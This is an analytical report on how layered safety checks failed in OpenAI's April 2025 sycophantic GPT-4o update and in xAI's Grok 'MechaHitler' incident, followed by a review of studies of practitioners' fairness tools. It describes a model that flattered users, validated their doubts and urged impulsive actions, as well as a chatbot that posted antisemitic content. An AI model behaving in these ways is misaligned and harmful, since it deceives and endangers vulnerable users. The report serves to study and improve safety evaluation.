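On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it a few days later. The update had made the chatbot sycophantic: it praised and agreed with people whether or not they deserved it. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could harm a person in a crisis.

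The update had first gone through several checks, which OpenAI describes in its account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
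| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

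OpenAI red teamed only its most capable new models and risky new products. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle", so may not have red teamed it.

### A known risk without a test

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in connection with GPT-4o. But no test in the release process measured it, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

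More tests of the existing kinds would not have helped. The safety evaluations mostly looked for people misusing the model, but a sycophantic chatbot can harm someone who asks for nothing forbidden. Two tests will both miss a harm that neither measures, even if their errors are independent. OpenAI also had tests for deception and invented facts, but it used them mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a release.

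### A warning that did not stop the release

According to OpenAI, the expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had already identified the model's sycophancy and set up a Slack channel to discuss it. In both accounts, managers released the update because its scores were good.

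Detecting a problem and acting on it are therefore separate steps. The testers had caught at least part of what the other checks missed, but the company weighed their opinion against the metrics and released the update anyway. The update would not have gone out if any one of the four checks had been able to block it.

Such a rule could also hold back harmless updates, because testers may feel uneasy about them too. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had objected to earlier updates. A delay of a few days might have been a sensible compromise. In that time, the testers could have written prompts that brought out the behaviour they disliked, and engineers could have counted how often the old and new versions flattered the user.

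### Changes that looked good separately

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal in training, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply two points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 1.2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest reply 0.8 points ahead, but adding both puts the flattering reply 0.4 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery.

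This explanation is less certain than the other two faults. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment", and the employees give a simpler account, that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. If that change alone was responsible, testing it for sycophancy was more important than testing the changes together. OpenAI could find out by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

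### How user feedback both hid and revealed the problem

OpenAI used people's reactions at three points. During training, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Before release, it counted the same kind of ratings in A/B tests. After release, staff monitored user feedback for problems.

The training reward and the A/B tests shared a weakness. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and that model then scores well on a test based on ratings. The A/B tests could reveal a model that people disliked, but they were badly suited to finding one that people liked because it flattered them.

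After release, many more people used the model, and they could explain what was wrong and share examples. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how people recognise sycophancy by comparing ChatGPT's replies with earlier versions, other chatbots or books, and how some pretend to be a second person to see whether the answer changes. A thumbs-up on a single reply contains none of this information. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority, which would explain how the model could do well in A/B tests and still cause an outcry.

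### From release to rollback

The withdrawal took about as long as the discovery:

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began the release, and it finished on Friday.
- By Sunday 27 April staff had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.
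- On Tuesday 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported.

The rollback was quick, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure. The restored version, from late March, was also a poor baseline for judging safety. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. An A/B test against it could show only whether the new model was better or worse, not whether either was acceptable.

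An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into them. But OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

### Whether OpenAI made the promised changes

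OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update.

OpenAI soon had sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader scored the tests, they would miss the same kinds of sycophancy that training missed.

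After some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it warmer and announced that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy", as Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reported. In October the company built tests for two related problems, unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot and poor replies to people with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 51% of the 15 August default model's replies on emotional reliance and 27% of those on mental health were acceptable, compared with 98% and 93% for a version released in October. These tests also use difficult prompts, so they don't give rates in ordinary use. But the results show that a good sycophancy score had offered little assurance about related harms.

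By November, both tests were part of the pre-release review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but OpenAI still released it.

A larger conflict between checks arose in August 2026. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. Live experiments found no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI launched the model while promising to investigate the disagreement. As in April 2025, the company gave more weight to reassuring live experiments than to a warning from another check. This time, though, the experiments measured harmful replies rather than users' approval, and OpenAI published the warning. It did not publish the size of the experiments, which determines how reassuring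 their results are. In November, it had acknowledged that A/B tests give imprecise estimates of such rare replies.

OpenAI now also simulates deployment to forecast bad behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. The company has clearly added tests, but there is less evidence that it gives testers' impressions more weight, since none of these documents describes an update that it held back because testers disliked it.

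### Grok and the instructions around the model

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, the language model hadn't changed, but an update to other software at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to what the model received. These included instructions not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to keep the reply engaging.

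xAI described two rounds of tests that it normally runs. Its staff test the language model alone, then connect it to Grok's instructions and tools and test the whole system, including with red teaming. The statement doesn't make clear whether anyone repeated the second round after the July update. Different checks would have had very different chances of catching such a change:

| Check or mitigation | Would it have covered the change? |
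|---|---|
| Tests of the language model alone | No, because the model was the same |
| Review of edits to the system prompt | Only if it included other software that adds text to the prompt |
| Tests of the whole system | Yes, if staff repeated them after every software update |
| Automatic comparison of the final instructions with an approved copy | Yes, before Grok posted anything |
| Gradual release | It would have limited the number of posts |
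| Output filter for hate speech | Yes, for posts that the filter recognised, whatever had caused them |
| Monitoring | Yes, but only after the first harmful posts |

The comparison with an approved copy would have taken the least work, since a short program can do it. The output filter is the most general, because nobody has to guess where a fault might arise. xAI chose a measure of this kind as an early response, and CBS News quoted the company as saying it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

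Testing the whole system matters for other chatbots as well. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used matched prompts to compare four companies' models in their chat products and through the developer interface. It found that sycophancy differed between the two, so a developer who tests only through the developer interface may misjudge what ordinary users see.

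xAI had already promised better checks two months earlier. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had circumvented the review of prompt changes. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish the prompts, prevent changes without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. If its July explanation is right, the first two measures could easily have missed the new fault, because the extra text came from other software and not from an edit to the published prompt.

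Monitoring did reveal the problem, but the response was slow. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 pm, so Grok kept running for at least three hours after they knew. The chatbot could do a lot of damage in that time. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from members of the US Congress, describes Grok repeating one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

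### How far to trust xAI's explanation

Parts of the account are credible. xAI published the added instructions and says it removed and varied them in experiments to find the lines responsible, but its statement doesn't include the results. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok was echoing extremist users. The historian Angus Johnston called that idea "easily falsified", according to an extract in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The instruction about offending people might explain some of the unprompted posts, but nobody outside xAI has shown that it does.

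Stanford HAI gives another cause, an update that relaxed Grok's safety filters. The members of Congress asked xAI whether its tests had shown any warning signs before the update. The company's record on disclosure doesn't help outsiders judge this. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that xAI released its next model that same month without the usual system card.

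If xAI is right that the added instructions caused the failure, a few sentences about tone and political correctness were enough to make the model praise Hitler, and its safety training provided little protection when another layer failed. xAI could test its explanation publicly by giving the same model the same X threads with and without the added instructions.

### What incident counts leave out

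Two cases can't show how often a set of checks fails, and this is hard to learn even from large collections of cases. Incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose 55% between 2024 and 2025, but the database doesn't count the systems in use, so incidents per use could still have fallen.

The totals also depend on how incidents are collected. Human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor gathers news reports automatically in several languages. In January 2026 alone, the monitor recorded 435 incidents, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Later additions can change the figures for past years. A single entry may concern one fraudulent website or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

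A survey has the advantage of a known number of respondents. In one by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations, while the share of organisations affected stayed the same. But organisations can report only the incidents they notice, and those with more AI systems have more chances of an incident.

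These figures can't show whether stacking checks works, because they don't include which checks each system had. Suppose 80 of 100 reported incidents involved products that had gone through red teaming, and those products accounted for 95% of all AI use. The rate of reported incidents per use would be nearly five times as high for the other products, even though the raw count would make red teaming look useless. The difference in rates still wouldn't prove that red teaming helped, since companies that do it may also have better filters.

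Case reports are better for finding out how a particular stack failed, provided they are accurate. Companies write most of them and have reasons to prefer some explanations, since outdated code, for example, is less embarrassing than poor safety training. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is more credible because it reflects badly on the company, but the Slack channel became known only through interviews with employees.

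Successful checks rarely produce a case report. If OpenAI had listened to its testers in April 2025, the public would probably never have heard of the update. The company could make such cases visible by reporting which updates its testers objected to, whether it released them, and what happened afterwards. Outsiders could then see whether a tester's unease is usually a good reason to stop a release.

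## Studies of developers: which tools are used, and how

Researchers who test a mitigation tool usually understand it and have time to run it properly. In a company, an engineer with a release deadline may run the same tool, and someone else decides whether its findings justify a delay. Studies of these engineers and decision-makers help explain why a tool that works in an experiment may catch little harm in practice.

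Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers conducted interviews in 106 of them, with an average of 27 people per study, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three studies observed and questioned people at work, and only two included controlled experiments. Experiments are rare partly because the review excluded tests of tools that involved no practitioners, such as comparisons of bias mitigations on public datasets. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, so the findings mainly describe Western companies.

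### More specialists and firmer routines

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as part of their work. Those who did test for it often did so because of a public scandal or one determined colleague. Some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias in advance.

Studies since 2023 describe established procedures for fairness testing, jobs such as AI ethics specialist, and internal databases of failures that users have reported. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. Practitioners also use toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 to audit products. In the earlier studies, many participants had never heard of such tools until a researcher showed them one.

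Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, so some of the apparent progress may come from differences in who researchers recruited, since companies with a responsible AI team are easier to study. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They also perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but their impressions don't show whether the systems they built did less harm.

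A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, which didn't include China, also found progress. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, and the number of AI governance roles grew by 17%. The average score for responsible AI maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. A typical organisation therefore has a policy but hasn't finished putting it into practice.

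### The stages and people that tools leave out

The inventory by Kuehnert and colleagues also shows that the supply of tools is uneven. Of its 226 tools, 82 came with some evidence that their creators had checked them. The table gives the share of these 82 that address each stage, and many address several.

| Stage | Share of the 82 checked tools |
|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17% |
| Problem formulation | 33% |
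| Data collection | 50% |
| Data processing | 54% |
| Statistical modelling | 60% |
| Testing | 48% |
| Validation | 51% |
| Deployment | 23% |
| Monitoring | 27% |

The differences between roles are larger. Developers can use 78% of these tools, and designers (including product managers) can use 54%. Only 18% serve an organisation's leaders, 11% its end users and 10% the people whom a system affects. Leaders have the most power to prevent a harmful project because they decide whether to build a system at all, but they have few tools to help them judge it.

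Only three of the 82 tools cover both the value proposition and monitoring stages. Two of them, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, cover all nine stages. Only one tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected communities a say in whether a system is worth building. Many of the other tools for affected people are for the monitoring stage, by which time the harm may already have happened. For example, one helps people find out whether a developer trained a model on their writing.

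Kuehnert and colleagues accepted a hypothetical case study as evidence that a tool had been checked, so many of the 82 tools may never have helped a real team. They also classified tools by the stage they address rather than by when people use them, so a model card counts under statistical modelling even though a customer may read it after release. They left out very narrow tools, such as those for one type of model at one stage, so a full count might be even more lopsided.

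In more than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers found that policies, guidelines or tools were too general for the work practitioners were doing. Practitioners also said that fairness toolkits focus on a finished model's predictions and give little help with exploring the data or choosing the model's inputs.

### Fairness tools in public code

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* looks for evidence that developers use fairness libraries in projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. In March 2025, the researchers searched for projects that mentioned any of 13 libraries and found 1,885 candidates. They removed projects that loaded a library without using it, as well as real-world projects with only one contributor, and checked the rest by hand, which left 204 projects.

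About 71% of the 204 were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials on reducing bias. The other 60 dealt with practical tasks, such as approving credit or predicting which patients will stay in treatment. Fifty of these 60 looked for bias using general measures, such as the number of false positives, which developers can adapt to compare groups. Ten used ready-made metrics for comparing groups. None used metrics designed for smaller subgroups, such as Black women, or for individuals.

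Of the mitigations in the 60 practical projects, 45% worked during training, 38% changed the training data and 17% adjusted finished predictions. The paper's separate counts of individual techniques give slightly different shares (51%, 33% and 16%) in the same order.

The researchers also report that most of the 204 projects used fairness libraries at more than one stage. This is weak evidence of how many developers combine mitigations, because the researchers identified the stages partly by searching for keywords. One of their examples of work on the data is a project that used a library only to convert its dataset, which has no effect on fairness.

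*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 tools, ten of them already known and the rest taken from the top results of GitHub searches. Developers had updated only 32% of the tools in the past year. A tool without recent updates may still work, but a team that depends on it may have to repair it when other software changes. Of the 62 tools, 30 only measure bias and 32 can also reduce it.

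About half of the active tools offer mitigation during training, which is also the most common kind of mitigation in the 60 projects. Developers may prefer these methods, or they may use whatever the active tools provide. Neither study is enough to determine which is true. Mim and colleagues also found that 52 tools support models that sort cases into categories, while only ten support language models or other language processing.

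Public code doesn't depend on what developers remember or choose to tell an interviewer, but it isn't a fair sample of how companies use these tools. A bank, for example, has little reason to publish the code of its loan model, so public code overrepresents tutorials, which are written to be shared. The 71% figure therefore doesn't mean that companies mostly use fairness tools for practice.

### When people misread the results

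Developers need to understand a tool's output as well as run the tool. Deng and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which reported that data scientists trusted charts explaining a model's predictions without fully understanding them. Some then found reasons to accept suspicious behaviour. For example, a chart might show that a bank's loan model relies heavily on the application number. This should make an engineer suspect a fault in the data, such as records that were sorted by outcome before they were numbered. An engineer who trusts the chart too much might instead decide that people who apply early are more careful with money.

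An earlier study led by Deng, published in 2022, found that participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring a sensitive attribute such as sex. This often fails because other information, such as occupation, can reveal much the same thing. Deleting the attribute can also hide the problem. If the bank no longer knows who belongs to group B, it can't tell that it is refusing 22% of that group's reliable borrowers.

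Balayn and colleagues reported a different misuse in 2023. Many practitioners computed every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked. This is easy to do with AIF360, which has about 70 metrics. The bank's model approves 60% of both groups, so a team could report that the model satisfies demographic parity and leave out the gap among reliable borrowers. Extra metrics then make harm easier to overlook, because each one is another chance of a reassuring result. A team can guard against this by choosing its metrics before it sees the scores.

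Tool use has grown since these studies, but understanding seems to have lagged. In 2025 interviewers still met practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits but didn't know how the major metrics differed, or how mitigations applied during training differed from those applied after it. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 also found people misreading or over-trusting explanations. But there are signs of greater skill too. In 2025 Habiba and colleagues found German practitioners adapting explanations to their readers. Deng and colleagues cite the same study as an example of misinterpretation, so the same group can evidently show both skill and misunderstanding.

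The review includes studies by each of its authors, so it partly summarises their own work. But other researchers have found similar problems. In one evaluation covered by Berman and colleagues, almost half of the participants couldn't correctly interpret what a model had done when they had only the tool to help them.

### Missing knowledge, time and agreement

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that even people responsible for preventing harm often lack the necessary expertise. Gaps in knowledge were also the obstacle that business leaders named most often in Stanford HAI's survey (59%), ahead of budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%).

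Unprompted questions on GitHub suggest the same. The study of fairness libraries also analysed 4,212 posts in which users and developers discussed problems with the software. About 20% asked for opinions, often about which kinds of unfairness to look for or which metric to use. Some people were unsure what "fairness" meant in their situation.

More than 120 studies also report that companies prioritise building and releasing products over responsible AI. Product teams often set timetables that leave time only for superficial tests. Leaders may resist work that would delay a launch, and engineers who could test for fairness are often busy building the model. Start-ups struggle most because they seldom have dedicated staff. Even in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, some organisations formally required fairness testing but assigned nobody with the skills to do it, so they could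 accurately report in a survey that they have a policy.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people involved with AI systems that combat human trafficking. They shared a commitment to preventing harm, but their professions and employers influenced which problems they recognised as ethical ones. For example, a system might treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A detective might consider a flagged advertisement a useful lead, while a support worker might worry that people who need no rescue will be put under surveillance. More testing time would not settle which of them should decide what the system looks for.

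### What people can and cannot report about their own work

Interviews are a good way to find out why a team skipped a test. An engineer can explain that a manager refused a two-week delay, a reason that would not appear in the code. Interviews can also reveal obstacles that researchers had not thought to ask about.

These studies are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is. A study can mention a problem because a few interviewees raised it, so the fact that 120 of 161 studies mention that responsible AI work is a low priority doesn't mean that three quarters of companies neglect it. People who are frustrated with their employer may also be more willing to talk, while others may exaggerate their company's efforts, especially if they are responsible for them.

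People also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study might well have said in a survey that they understood the charts. The researchers discovered the errors only because they knew what the charts meant.

Even a clear trend in self-reports can have opposite explanations. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations rating their response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, while the share that saw a need for improvement rose from 13% to 21%. The organisations' responses may have become worse, or their leaders may have become more realistic after dealing with more incidents, in which case the lower ratings would be a good sign.

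### Testing whether a tool changes anything

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by measuring what happens when people use a tool, but they rarely do. Of the 37 publications that Berman and colleagues analysed, only four directly discuss effectiveness. Two describe attempts to study it, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third claims that a workshop guide has an impact on society, and the fourth notes that usability measures capture only part of a project's success. Most of the other evaluations concern usability. Workshops were the most common method, used in nine publications, while seven used worked examples to demonstrate a tool.

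Ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose. Some tools are meant to make a team stop and reconsider its plans, which busy people may dislike. A version with fewer questions would probably get better ratings but change fewer decisions. One evaluation found a similar trade-off between an automated tool and an interactive one. Automation made users more efficient, but the researchers warned that people might understand less because they explored less.

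Karen Boyd's 2021 experiment on datasheets came closer to measuring an effect. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while working with a dataset that had serious ethical problems, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those with the datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often.

Boyd's result is encouraging evidence that documentation helps people notice problems, although the groups were small. It doesn't show that a team would act on them. In the meal-planning example, the datasheet stated that no dietitian had checked the allergen labels. Boyd's result suggests that engineers with the datasheet would be more likely to raise the issue, but it doesn't show whether anyone would then pay a dietitian. Newer experiments have a similar limit. For instance, Park and colleagues compared students auditing with and without AI help, and measured what they found in short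 sessions, but not whether a company fixed it.

### From an experiment to a hurried team

Berman and colleagues also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions. Participants in a laboratory study usually work alone on a prepared task, with time set aside for it. The data often comes from a public dataset that includes each person's sex and race, which a bank may not know about its applicants.

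Study participants also have more authority than developers often have at work. In one study, researchers gave participants a colleague's analysis and told them they would make the decision for their team. In a company, the person who finds a problem often has to convince a manager, who may have already promised a customer a delivery date.

Time pressure can also make separate checks fail together. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of serious faults, independently of each other, so together they miss 4%. If the team skips both before one release in four, and faults are equally common in every release, it misses all the faults in the rushed releases and 4% of those in the others, or 28% overall. Adding a third such check would reduce this only to about 26% if the team skipped it at the same times. Always running the first two would reduce it to 4%.

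Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible AI work lasts longer when companies build it into product reviews and launch decisions than when it is a separate activity. This is a reason to make existing checks hard to skip before adding more. But a team can run a required fairness test without reading the result, and practitioners in several studies worried that shortages of time and staff were turning their work into box-ticking.

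A field trial could measure how much of a tool's benefit remains under these conditions. Berman and colleagues look to education and medicine, where researchers test interventions despite large differences between schools or hospitals. A technology company could give a tool to a random half of its product teams, wait six months before giving it to the rest, and compare the serious faults that reach users. The comparison would be harder if teams shared the tool or its developers changed it halfway through. The company would also need to search for faults equally hard in both groups, because a tool that helps people notice faults could otherwise make the teams using it look worse.

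### How far the findings apply to generative AI

Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues review concern predictive models, and Deng and colleagues warn that research on generative AI is still scarce. Some findings probably apply to generative AI too, since developers facing a deadline can shorten a red-teaming exercise as easily as a fairness test. Chatbot developers can also choose the benchmark on which their model scores best.

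Other problems may be new or more severe with generative products, because the company that trains the model and the company that sells the application often hold different information. The model developer may not see how people use the application, and the application developer may not know how the model was trained. A company that wants to test for bias may not have the user data the test requires. A study of one team at one company could easily miss these gaps.

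Deng and colleagues call for research inside the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where rapid development may create different pressures. They also urge researchers to study how several methods work together in an organisation, because evaluations usually cover one method at a time. Such a study could follow a warning from the person who first raises it to the person who decides on the release, and record which other checks supported or contradicted it.
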